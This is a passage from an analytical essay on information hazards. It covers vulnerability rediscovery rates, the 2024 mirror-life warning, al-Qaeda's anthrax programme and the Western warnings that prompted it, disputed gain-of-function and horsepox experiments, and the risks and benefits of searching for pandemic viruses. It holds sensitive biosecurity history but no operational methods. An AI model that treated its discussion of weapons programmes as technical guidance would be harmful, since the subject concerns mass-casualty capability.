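The true value of *q* may be higher, because Herr and colleagues, like Ozment, could count only the flaws that a second person reported before the first report became public. Adversaries have much longer to look for a flaw that nobody reports. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish company both found it within a few days.

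On the other hand, most of the people in these records were reporting flaws to get them fixed. A second finder of that kind does no damage, and would have got the flaw fixed if the first had said nothing. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) similarly argues that the value of a report depends partly on how likely an adversary was to exploit the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it. Adversaries may also look for different flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that this might explain their low rate. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes their suggestion but objects that a proper comparison needs the date each party found the flaw, and that RAND probably lacked the second date.

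Direct evidence about adversaries is very limited. After hackers leaked tools belonging to the US National Security Agency, it emerged that someone else had already used one of the five serious flaws among them. That would be a rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on that figure because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its collection leaked.

### How long a flaw stays secret

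The disagreement depends as much on the damage done in secret as on the rate of rediscovery. Rescorla thought secret attacks would last about a month. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after its initial discovery. About a quarter last no more than a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years.

Both estimates could be right. Somebody will probably notice soon if an adversary attacks thousands of computers, but he may keep the flaw for years if he uses it only against a few chosen targets. The amount of damage could differ greatly between the two periods, and neither estimate measures it. Still, the RAND figures weaken Rescorla's reason for thinking that the secret attacks add almost nothing.

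They also show how much *q* depends on the length of time considered. About three-quarters of the exploits would become known within nine and a half years. If adversaries had a 75% chance of finding a flaw over that period, the secret attacks would have to do only a third as much damage as the public ones, ignoring any discount for delay, which is a much easier condition to meet than any in the table.

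In a conference talk, Ablon explained how both sides could use the RAND results. A low rate of rediscovery may mean that software has so many flaws that fixing one gives little protection, or that each flaw is so hard to find that others are unlikely to find it. Either is a reason for a government to keep a flaw for its own use. But someone who thinks the damage could be very large may consider even a small chance of rediscovery too risky.

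Automated tools make these old rates a poor guide to the present. Ozment expected people with similar tools to find the same flaws, and Herr and colleagues add that adversaries are more likely to use a tool if it is widely available. By the same reasoning, if defenders and adversaries used similar AI systems to look for flaws, they would find the same ones more often, making silence riskier. These systems could also make publication riskier by helping adversaries turn a patch into an attack before users install the patch. People in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit once they had found a suitable flaw. Whether faster discovery helps defenders therefore depends largely on whether patching speeds up as much.

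The case for finding and repairing flaws is good when programs update themselves quickly, because publishing the flaws then does little damage. It is much weaker for old equipment that nobody updates, because defenders cannot prevent attacks merely by knowing about a flaw.

### Why software may be a misleading model

The rediscovery figures support Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about applying the norms of software security to fields where repairs are slower. The break-even condition requires publication to avert more than 87% of the harm if an adversary is certain to learn from it and had a 12.7% chance of finding the danger anyway. A fast and effective patch might do that, but a vaccine that takes years to develop, or advice that people only sometimes follow, almost certainly would not.

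Outside software, the case for openness usually requires a higher chance that others will rediscover a finding, or a different kind of benefit. A finding might be so obvious that any competent adversary would already know it. Publication might help with many dangers besides the one it reveals, as a study of how a virus spreads can help doctors treat related natural viruses. It might also persuade people not to create the hazard at all. Software researchers rarely consider this possibility because telling criminals that their attacks are harmful does not stop them.

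### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror life, which does not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally infect bacteria probably couldn't infect it. The scientists feared that it could spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

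Some researchers had been working towards mirror cells out of curiosity and in the hope of medical uses. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who signed the warning, had been one of them and gave up the work. The signatories recommended that nobody create mirror organisms or fund attempts to do so unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages and invited other scientists to look for mistakes in it.

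Publication had the drawback of telling everyone, including any future adversary, that a mirror bacterium might be an exceptionally dangerous weapon. But the scientists thought that no one could create one for at least a decade, and that doing so would need large investments and major technical advances. If they had kept quiet, other laboratories would have had no reason to stop developing the necessary techniques.

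A private warning might have persuaded the few laboratories that were already trying to make mirror cells. It could not have reached scientists who had yet to enter the field, or shown funders why they should refuse a promising proposal. Outside experts would also have had no chance to correct the argument. Scientists who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the subject widely opposed making a complete mirror organism, but disagreed about how much of the research leading up to one should stop.

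The earlier break-even calculation assumed that inquiry makes the hazard more likely. A warning like this can make it less likely. Suppose that, without the warning, there is a 20% chance that well-meaning scientists will create the organism and a 1% chance that an adversary will. If the warning cuts the first chance by three-quarters and doubles the second, the total falls from 21% to 7%. Now suppose the chances are 1% for the scientists and 5% for an adversary. The same warning would raise the total from 6% to just over 10%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

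Warnings therefore help most when the people likely to create the hazard mean well and would stop if they understood it. The scientists who studied mirror cells seem to fit that description, as did Berg's laboratory in 1972, but people who break into computers for money do not.

The balance may change as the technology improves. Crawford and colleagues point out that publishing the smallpox genome was not particularly dangerous at the time, because nobody could yet print a virus from its sequence. DNA printing later became cheap, and the genome was still online. If mirror bacteria ever become easy to make, adversaries will still be able to read the 2024 warning. The case for publishing it therefore depends on using the years before then to prevent the work or prepare a defence.

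## Whether hostile actors act on what hazard research reveals

Adversaries can read the warning about mirror life, but they may not act on it. The break-even condition depends heavily on how often they act on such warnings. If they never do, a defender can investigate in public without making an attack more likely. For biological weapons, the best-known evidence that adversaries do act on warnings is a message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda.

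### A message from Kabul

Alan Cullison was covering the war in Afghanistan for the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2001 when he had to replace a smashed laptop. According to ArtsJournal (2004), he paid $1,100 for two computers that turned out to be al-Qaeda's. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) described hundreds of files on one of them, dating from early 1997 to autumn 2001. Cullison's September 2004 article about the computers in *The Atlantic* contains the message about weapons.

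*Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, a 2009 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy, quotes the message from *The Atlantic* and dates it 15 April 1999. Zawahiri was writing to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that, dangerous as these weapons were, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its constant warnings about how easy they were to make.

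The programme almost certainly began in the spring of 1999, but some later accounts get the date wrong. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* gives 2001, and adds that Zawahiri copied methods from scientific journals and that al-Qaeda began growing anthrax. Its phrase for what he had been reading matches the Combating Terrorism Center article word for word, but that article puts the start in May 1999. In that article, he only sent Atif a list of references and suggested finding someone who could get hold of them. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004), which quotes Cullison directly, also gives 1999, and the Long War Journal (2005) gives April of that year.

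The programme's starting budget was $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed, looked in Europe for a dangerous strain of anthrax and for vaccines. He reported that he could get neither and asked for more money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. Al-Qaeda abandoned his laboratory in Kandahar after the American-led invasion of October 2001, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

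People still disagree about how far the two men got. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that they obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than the intelligence agencies first thought, but the agencies had known very little, and the commission doubted some of the reports it relied on. Rauf's letters describe only failure. Al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack.

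### What one message can show

Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, Atif, and had no obvious reason to lie about where the idea came from, so his message is better evidence than a public speech or a confession. But he was also trying to win Atif's support for a project, and an enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for acquiring it. He may have exaggerated the importance of the Western warnings.

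Al-Qaeda was already interested in weapons of mass destruction. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, it had a committee on them from the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced the interest to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An al-Qaeda weapons maker known as Abu Khabab was working independently before the programme formally began, according to the Long War Journal.

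Sharaf-al-Din (1999), in *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons*, reported that defendants before an Egyptian military court had confessed that the group already had biological weapons. The report appeared nearly six weeks before Zawahiri's message. But confessions in such a court are poor evidence, and Zawahiri's message reads as if the project was just starting.

These accounts fit together if al-Qaeda already wanted a weapon that could kill on a large scale, and Western warnings led it to consider biological and chemical weapons more seriously. The Long War Journal's summary of the message supports this reading, since in it Zawahiri complains that the group was slow to see the value of these weapons, as opposed to nuclear ones. The warnings would then be an attention hazard, but a narrower one than if they had given peaceful people the idea of mass murder.

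Zawahiri did not say which warnings he meant. The Combating Terrorism Center article, following the biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg, suggests he may have meant one from William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. If that was the source, al-Qaeda was responding to a politician's warning and turned to the scientific literature only afterwards. According to *Bioweapons*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of one of his books, Leitenberg also thought people had grossly exaggerated the threat of catastrophic bioterrorism. If Cohen exaggerated too, his claim was not strictly an information hazard, because Bostrom's definition covers only true information.

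The message is therefore fairly good evidence that public alarm can influence what a hostile group tries to do, but much weaker evidence that the alarm did harm. Al-Qaeda spent a small sum and more than two years on a weapon it never used, and in the meantime planned the attacks of September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners. In principle, a warning could save lives by drawing an adversary towards a weapon he cannot make. But al-Qaeda spent too little on the weapon to have taken much away from other plots, and with a few more years in Kandahar it might have succeeded.

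### Four disputed experiments

Cohen's warning was about a weapon that people had known of for decades. Experiments whose critics predicted misuse are a better test of whether adversaries use new findings. Lewis and colleagues examine three such experiments and mention a fourth, published in 2018.

Critics of the mousepox work by Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues feared that someone would repeat it with smallpox. The Australian government accepted publication largely because it worried that another laboratory would alter a contagious virus in the same way without realising what it might create. Some specialists thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough, which prompted efforts to develop drugs against smallpox.

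Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the two H5N1 teams. They wanted to know whether bird flu could evolve to spread between people, and each produced a strain that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Supporters said the results would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in nature. The World Health Organization had confirmed 860 human cases of H5N1 from 2003 to early 2018, 454 of them fatal.

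Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the American biosecurity board first wanted the H5N1 teams to publish their main findings without the detailed methods, but later approved full publication of revised papers, which appeared in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments from January 2012 to February 2013. In 2014 the US government paused its funding for similar work after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 at government laboratories. By then the debate had shifted from terrorists to accidents, whose risk is easier to estimate because they leave a record.

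The researchers who studied the botulinum toxin, Barash, Arnon and colleagues, themselves asked the journal to let them leave out its genetic sequence. This limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment, and may have delayed the discovery that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure may have been better on balance, because the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror. They are more worried about mousepox, where the worst outcome was a vaccine-resistant smallpox epidemic.

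In the fourth experiment, a team at the University of Alberta re-created horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA, hoping to make a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that publishing the work would make it easier to re-create smallpox. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) reply in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* that the paper was not a recipe for smallpox and that much of the information was already public. They add that many countries have stocks of smallpox vaccine, which should deter an attack.

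DiEuliis and Gronvall accept that the paper could help experienced people but argue that the skill involved rules out many others. This is only partly reassuring, because experienced people are the most likely to succeed. The danger depends on how many of them want to do harm, and how many of those would not have managed without the paper. DiEuliis and Gronvall do not estimate either number, and probably could not have.

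None of these four experiments has led to any publicly known misuse. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but we can learn little about small risks from four cases. If each paper had a 1% chance of leading to an attack, there would still be a 96% chance of seeing no attack after all four. Even at 50% each, the chance of seeing none would be one in sixteen. A 1% risk would matter enormously if the attack were a smallpox epidemic, yet we can barely distinguish it from no risk using these cases. We can learn even less from the toxin case, because the researchers withheld the most dangerous detail and the danger turned out to be smaller than they thought.

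### Governments that watch each other's research

Like Row in Osborne's game, a government may protect itself against another country's research without learning the results. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development of biological weapons but allows research for protection. Scientists who want to know how dangerous a new weapon would be may do much the same experiments as scientists who want to build it, so an outsider has to guess what the work is for. A wrong guess can start a weapons programme even if the research found nothing.

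Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel raised this worry about American biodefence in 2004, and Jonathan Tucker raised it again in 2006. Other governments had plenty to notice. *Bioweapons* describes a coming surge in secret American research on biological threats, including possible new agents. Bill Frist, then the Senate majority leader, wanted a research effort bigger than the Manhattan Project.

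How alarmed a rival should be depends on how often a purely defensive country would do the same research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival initially sees a 10% chance that its neighbour has a weapons programme, and that any country with one would certainly do the research it has just noticed. Its estimate should rise to only 18% if half of all defensive countries would do that research too, but to 69% if only one in twenty would. Ordinary vaccine research should therefore cause little alarm. Creating a new pathogen to study it is far more likely to look like a weapons effort, and secrecy would add to the suspicion if defensive countries usually publish.

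Withholding methods may keep them from terrorists, but DiEuliis and Gronvall point out that restricting what American scientists can share with foreigners may make the United States look as if it is breaking the treaty. Inviting foreign inspectors into a laboratory would reassure their governments but also show them more of the work.

According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that they must think such weapons useful. It then developed its own and used them in the Second World War. This case is more serious than al-Qaeda's because people died. But Japan was reacting to a treaty, so the case shows only that a peaceful act can alert a government to a hostile possibility, not how often defensive research has that effect. That frequency is hard to measure because a government that starts a secret weapons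 programme in response to someone else's research is unlikely to disclose its reasons.

### Ideas and practical skill

Sceptics reply that would-be attackers have always had enough ideas but lack the skill to carry them out. An attacker has to obtain a dangerous organism, produce it in quantity, keep it in a usable form and spread it, and each step needs people who have done similar work. The Combating Terrorism Center article notes that even the American and Soviet military programmes, with their large teams of experts, had whole lines of research fail. Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and legal protection as a religious body, yet it acquired only a harmless strain of anthrax, and its attempt to spread it in Tokyo in 1993 failed.

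A government could give a terrorist group what it lacked, but *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Bain and Cirincione, 2006) stated that no state was known to have helped such a group obtain biological weapons, and that fewer states had weapons programmes than fifteen years earlier. One reason, according to the Combating Terrorism Center article, is that a state that supplied such a weapon would risk massive retaliation if anyone found out.

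Zawahiri seems to have agreed with the sceptics about the importance of skill, because he told Atif that finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest way to proceed. His group then failed to find one who could do the job. That failure is probably the best explanation of why Western warnings led to so little.

Harmouch disagrees. She thinks al-Qaeda had the ability but American counterterrorism stopped it, and that cheap gene-editing kits, DNA synthesis and language models that can generate instructions are now removing the technical barriers. She is right that a barrier from 2001 may not last, which matters because a published idea will still be available if the barrier falls. But she is too quick to infer that cheap tools will produce capable attackers. A kit or a set of instructions does not replace practice unless it also helps people notice and correct their mistakes. Aum Shinrikyo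 and al-Qaeda failed even though they could already buy equipment and read instructions.

Even if the sceptics are right, open inquiry may not be safe. The break-even condition compares the increase in the hazard's probability with its original probability, and attackers' lack of skill reduces both. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will attempt an attack, a warning raises this to 20%, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The warning then doubles the probability of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, so defenders must use it to avert at least half the harm to break even.

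The objection is stronger if the people whom a warning attracts are less skilled than those who would have tried anyway. If only one in a thousand of their attempts succeeds, the warning raises the probability of a successful attack by a tenth, and defenders need to avert only about 9% of the harm to offset this. Such a low success rate seems plausible for an amateur who gets the idea from television, but less so for a state laboratory. Lack of skill also matters more for a disease that could arise naturally, because it makes deliberate misuse less likely without reducing the natural risk, and research may help with both.

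The sceptics also overlook the practical skill that people acquire by doing research. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He died before he could stand trial, and some people still doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, his job had given him both the skill and the material, so he didn't need to learn anything from a publication. Defensive research would then have made the attack possible, but withholding its findings from outsiders would not have prevented it.

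### Evidence that could settle the question

Most of what an adversary learns from research stays hidden, particularly if he uses it successfully. A government with a secret weapons programme also hides which research it reads. The public knows about Zawahiri's message because the people who took al-Qaeda's computers happened to sell them to a journalist. There may be many similar messages that nobody has found, or there may be none.

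Known attempts are also too rare to calculate a rate from. Many hostile people presumably heard the same warnings as Zawahiri and did nothing, but they left no files to count, so his case cannot show how likely hostile actors are to act on a warning. Nobody knows how many people read the four experiments with bad intentions and then gave up, or are still trying. The record therefore gives little reason for people who already worry about information hazards to stop seeing al-Qaeda as the visible part of a larger problem, or for people who don't to stop seeing it as a failed project with a tiny budget.

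Researchers could check whether interest in a weapon tended to begin soon after officials or scientists discussed it in public if they had dated files from many hostile groups and state programmes, including files on projects that failed or were abandoned. They could also compare the weapons that adversaries chose with the ones that had received the most publicity. If adversaries often pursued heavily publicised weapons that suited them badly, that would be strong evidence of an attention hazard, because they would have had little other reason to choose them.

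Attempts to misuse published findings should be more common than attacks, so they would be more informative. DiEuliis and Gronvall describe how companies that make DNA to order can flag requests for sequences that resemble smallpox and check who is asking. If the companies pooled their records, researchers could compare the number of suspicious requests before and after the horsepox paper, adjusting for market growth and changes in screening. A jump would suggest that people were acting on the paper. A steady number would be somewhat reassuring, though screening misses some orders, and an experienced adversary might know how to avoid it.

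Studying how governments react would require different records, showing what officials in one country believed about another's laboratories and what they decided as a result. Those files may stay closed for decades. In the meantime, before funding a defensive project, a country could ask foreign scientists how they would interpret it. The country would at least learn whether the project looked like a weapon to people who did not know its purpose.

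## Whether searching for pandemic viruses does more harm than good

Hostile people may seldom act on published research, but a study can still do more harm than good if one misuse could kill millions. The balance depends partly on how many lives the study could save. Researchers have tried to compare these harms and benefits for *pandemic virus identification*, the practice of testing unknown viruses to see whether they could cause a pandemic among people with no immunity to them.

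The search for pandemic viruses has two stages. Field teams first sample wild animals for new viruses, which some scientists call viral prospecting. Laboratories then test the most worrying viruses for signs that they could infect people and spread. Knowing which virus would start a pandemic could help both vaccine developers and attackers, who can do little with a list of a thousand unfamiliar viruses.

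### The case for searching

About 60% of emerging disease events begin with spillover, the passage of a pathogen from an animal to a person, and about 70% of those start in wildlife, according to an estimate cited in *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?* (Aatresh and Lipsitch, 2025). Supporters of searching for dangerous viruses in animals hope that finding one in a species of bat, for example, would let local officials warn people who hunt the bats or work near their caves. They also hope it would let vaccine developers start work before the first outbreak.

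Even modest success in searching for pandemic viruses would save many lives. In *Estimated future mortality from pathogens of epidemic and pandemic potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used computer simulations to estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. The Global Virome Project, a plan launched in 2018 to catalogue the viruses of wild animals, aimed to raise $1.2 billion over ten years. If it cut those deaths by 1%, it would save 25,000 lives a year at about $4,800 per life. *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects on pandemics prediction* defends the price by comparing it with the $2.7 billion cost of the Human Genome Project and the far larger economic losses from COVID-19.

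A small added risk would cancel the benefit. If the search added a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic that killed 25 million people, it would cause an average of 25,000 deaths a year.

### What the searches have produced

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) and the University of California, Davis ran a virus search called PREDICT from 2009 through 2020, with partners in more than 30 countries. Its teams took more than 500,000 samples, mostly from over 70,000 animals, and found more than 800 new viruses. According to Aatresh and Lipsitch, only one new species from this work is known to cause disease in people, and researchers found it while helping to investigate an outbreak that had already begun.

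One estimate puts the number of unknown animal viruses that could infect people at 10,000, and another at more than 600,000. At PREDICT's pace, finding them all would take about 140 years if the lower estimate is right and more than 8,000 if the higher one is. A programme ten times as fast would still need centuries to find the higher number.

Aatresh and Lipsitch also asked whether finding a virus early leads to an earlier vaccine. Of the roughly 250 viruses known to infect people, they identified 11 that scientists had isolated from animals or insects before the first known human outbreak. Three of the 11 have since caused notable outbreaks. Scientists had known of Rift Valley fever since 1931 and Zika since 1947, but neither had a licensed human vaccine when Aatresh and Lipsitch wrote. For the third, monkeypox, doctors were using vaccines designed for smallpox.

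They then looked at the viruses that four major health bodies consider priorities for vaccine research and found that modern prospecting had contributed no new viruses to those lists. Developers already have plenty of known targets, since 10 of the 26 virus families that infect people have no approved human vaccine against any member. Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, is also a known target and still had no approved vaccine in 2025. Researchers isolated it from Egyptian fruit bats in 2007, but work on vaccines had grown mainly in response to an outbreak in Angola that began in 2004 and killed more than 225 people.

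This is strong evidence that a lack of known viruses is not what holds vaccines back. Another of their arguments is weaker. They point out that only two of the seven international health emergencies they list from 2009 to 2022 involved a new strain or species. But counting all seven equally obscures the fact that those two, the 2009 flu and COVID-19, became pandemics, which are what the searchers most want to prevent. Aatresh and Lipsitch partly answer this objection by noting that both viruses came from families scientists had already studied extensively. The first coronavirus vaccine, for example, drew on years of research into SARS and MERS, which had already caused outbreaks in people.

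Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026), in *The value of virological research in wildlife*, object that licensed vaccines are the wrong test. A vaccine can take many years to develop, and nobody can measure how well it works unless the virus is circulating. They compare the test to judging a fitness programme by its Olympic medals. Knowing about a virus in advance can help scientists check diagnostic tests, model outbreaks and choose strains for future vaccines. It can also let officials act while the virus is only in animals, which is much less disruptive than containing it in people.

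Lowen and colleagues give good examples, but they mostly concern viruses that scientists already know. Tracking dangerous flu in migratory birds helps farmers protect their animals and workers, and finding the bat colonies that carry Marburg helps officials warn people nearby. Lowen and colleagues concede that just cataloguing unknown viruses probably has little direct benefit for public health at present. Lipsitch and Aatresh (2026) answer in *Reply to Lowen et al.* that governments have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that cataloguing, partly because its leading supporters promised vaccines. They accept that basic research can have unforeseen benefits, but they see this as an argument for basic research in general. They think a programme that asks for public money to prevent pandemics should show that it helps prevent them.

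The case for targeted prevention is therefore stronger than the case for vaccines, though mainly for known viruses. In *A Roadmap of Primary Pandemic Prevention Through Spillover Investigation*, Gurley and Plowright (2025) are also sceptical about virus discovery. They write that it has produced interesting findings but no data that health officials could act on, because it does not show which pathogens are passing into people or how. They would rather investigate actual spillovers.

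### A weapon for many people at once

Some critics worry less that searches for pandemic viruses will fail, which would mainly waste money, than that one will succeed. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, Esvelt (2021), a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a congressional subcommittee responsible for nonproliferation that recent technology had made pandemics a growing danger to national security. Esvelt noted that COVID-19 had already killed more Americans than combat in all the country's wars.

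His argument depends on how many people would gain the ability to start a pandemic. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a virus copies itself, so a small group that had one could do enormous harm. If scientists publish a virus's genome along with credible evidence that it could cause a pandemic, everyone able to make a virus from its genome acquires a weapon at the same time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people could start a pandemic deliberately, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying and succeeding in a given year. The chance of a deliberate pandemic would then be about 1% a year, compared with about 0.01% if only 100 people were capable. The danger therefore grows as more people learn the necessary skills, even if nobody becomes more hostile.

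The evidence that the virus is dangerous may matter as much as the genome. An attacker has little reason to work on a virus that will probably turn out to be harmless, but he could learn from laboratory tests which viruses are dangerous. He would also have an advantage over defenders, because he can choose the virus that scientists have named. A vaccine against one animal virus prevents a natural pandemic only if that virus spills over, and thousands of others might do so instead.

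This advantage depends on the tests being right. In 2016, PREDICT found Bombali virus, a new relative of Ebola that appears able to enter human cells. Nobody has documented a human infection, and later studies suggested that the virus is unlikely to cause serious disease in people, so an attacker who picked a virus like this would have wasted his time.

Critics of the search also have to be careful when combining their arguments. If prospecting almost never finds a virus that could cause a pandemic, it will save few lives but also help few attackers. Tests that could reliably identify such viruses would increase both the benefit and the danger. Only the risk of accidents while collecting and testing samples does not depend on the search succeeding.

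### Accidents and misuse

Investigating whether a virus is dangerous can increase the danger through accidents, even if the work is secret and nobody intends harm. Animals that carry dangerous viruses have bitten, and sometimes infected, the biologists sampling them. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* adds that even high-containment laboratories have an appreciable accident rate.

Publication can make accidents more likely, though. When a team announces that a virus could start a pandemic, other well-meaning laboratories may want to study it, and some will have poorer safeguards. Selgelid reports that the American biosecurity board called this danger proliferation and included it in a list of risks for the government to assess in gain-of-function research. Such research involves experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The board separately listed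 the risk that published studies would help someone with bad intentions.

The assessment followed the government's 2014 pause in funding. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the National Institutes of Health gave Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis firm, a $1.1 million contract for it. Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists the four parts of the work: accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of information, and benefits. Withholding a paper would not prevent harm from deliberate acts such as the theft of a virus.

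In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016), who led Gryphon's study, describes its assessment of accidents as quantitative and its assessment of security risks as only semi-quantitative, which usually means scoring or ranking risks without giving each one a probability. The difference was reasonable, since accidents leave more of a record, but it meant that nobody could add the two risks, subtract the benefits and get a single figure for lives saved or lost.

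The study also cannot settle the argument about virus hunting, because it measured how much riskier it is to work on modified flu viruses and coronaviruses than on the natural strains. A team that identifies a dangerous wild virus has not modified it, so Gryphon's method would count the virus as part of the baseline and put the added risk at zero, however dangerous the virus was.

### An estimate in lives

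In *Risk-Benefit Assessment of Pandemic Virus Identification*, an MIT master's thesis, Jeyapragasan (2024) attempted the full comparison. The thesis models the lives that identification might save by reducing the risk of natural pandemics, and the lives that might be lost through accidents and deliberate misuse. Many of the important inputs came from surveys of experts. The model estimates the value of identifying a single virus capable of causing a pandemic, not the value of a whole search programme.

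Jeyapragasan estimated that identifying such a virus could save lives, but that the expected deaths from accidents and misuse were substantially higher than the expected number of lives saved. Many of the inputs had wide confidence intervals because the experts disagreed, particularly about how likely governments were to fund vaccines and treatments and how likely someone was to misuse the virus. Jeyapragasan calls the estimates exploratory and offers them mainly as a guide for later work.

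A much simpler calculation, using invented numbers rather than the thesis's, shows why those two inputs matter so much. Suppose a virus has a 1% chance of causing a natural pandemic that would kill 10 million people, an average of 100,000 deaths. If scientists identify the virus, governments may fund a vaccine, which would halve the deaths however the pandemic began. Identifying it also adds a 0.05% chance of an accidental pandemic and some chance of a deliberate one.

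| Chance that governments fund the vaccine | Added chance of a deliberate pandemic | Expected deaths | Change from not identifying the virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 139,500 | 39,500 more |
| 100% | 0.5% | 77,500 | 22,500 fewer |
| 20% | 0.01% | 95,400 | 4,600 fewer |
| 20% | None | 94,500 | 5,500 fewer |

Changing either input can reverse the answer. With a 20% chance of funding, identification breaks even when the added chance of a deliberate pandemic is about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. An expert probably could not tell whether the true figure is above or below that. The risk of accidents alone can also decide the matter. If it were 0.2% instead of 0.05%, identifying the virus would increase expected deaths by 8,000 even if nobody misused it.

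The result also depends on how an analyst combines the experts' answers. Suppose nine experts put the added chance of a deliberate pandemic at 0.01% and the tenth puts it at 5%. The average is about 0.5%, which gives the worst result in the table, while the typical expert's answer of 0.01% gives a small benefit. An analyst who trusts all ten equally has good reason to use the average when calculating an expected value, but her conclusion then depends almost entirely on one person. This can easily happen when experts disagree widely about a rare disaster.

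Esvelt supervised the thesis nearly three years after he told Congress that this research was dangerous. His earlier position is a reason to want someone with no public position, or the opposite one, to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't make the result wrong. The thesis is probably better evidence that a negative value is plausible than that it is large. It also provides little evidence about cheaper or safer projects that never identify a new pandemic threat, such as watching for a known virus in poultry.

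### How much the experts know

Other surveys suggest that experts know least about deliberate misuse. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares specialists in biological risk with superforecasters (people with a good record of predicting world events) in the same forecasting tournament.

| | Superforecasters' median | Biological risk experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
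| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups nearly agree about natural catastrophes, but the experts think extinction from an engineered pathogen is a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters do. The experts may know more. People who worry about engineered pandemics may also be more likely to study them for a living, so the experts' greater alarm doesn't necessarily come from their knowledge.

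Surveys can also attract an unusual group of people. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* describes a survey that only 46 of the 1,500 experts approached completed, perhaps because the organisers had warned them that it would take between 5 and 15 hours. Those 46 put the chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe in 2028 at 0.3%. The post advises readers not to change their minds much because of the survey, which is sensible given how few people completed it.

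Estimates of accidents have a somewhat better basis. *Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* applies a simple model to historical data. According to a summary of the post, accidental pandemics are less likely than natural ones but could become about as likely if research keeps growing. In the forecasting tournament, both groups expected fewer than one laboratory escape that killed at least 1,000 people by 2050. But Williams, Lewis and colleagues warn in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* that there is little data on how often accidents or misuse happen, or how much harm they do.

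The benefits are also hard to count. If officials persuade people to stay out of a cave and no outbreak follows, nobody can tell whether one would have happened otherwise. Lowen and colleagues would point out that a model that counts only vaccines leaves out this kind of benefit. But an uncounted benefit may also be small, and people who want funding have a reason to overstate it.

### What governments did

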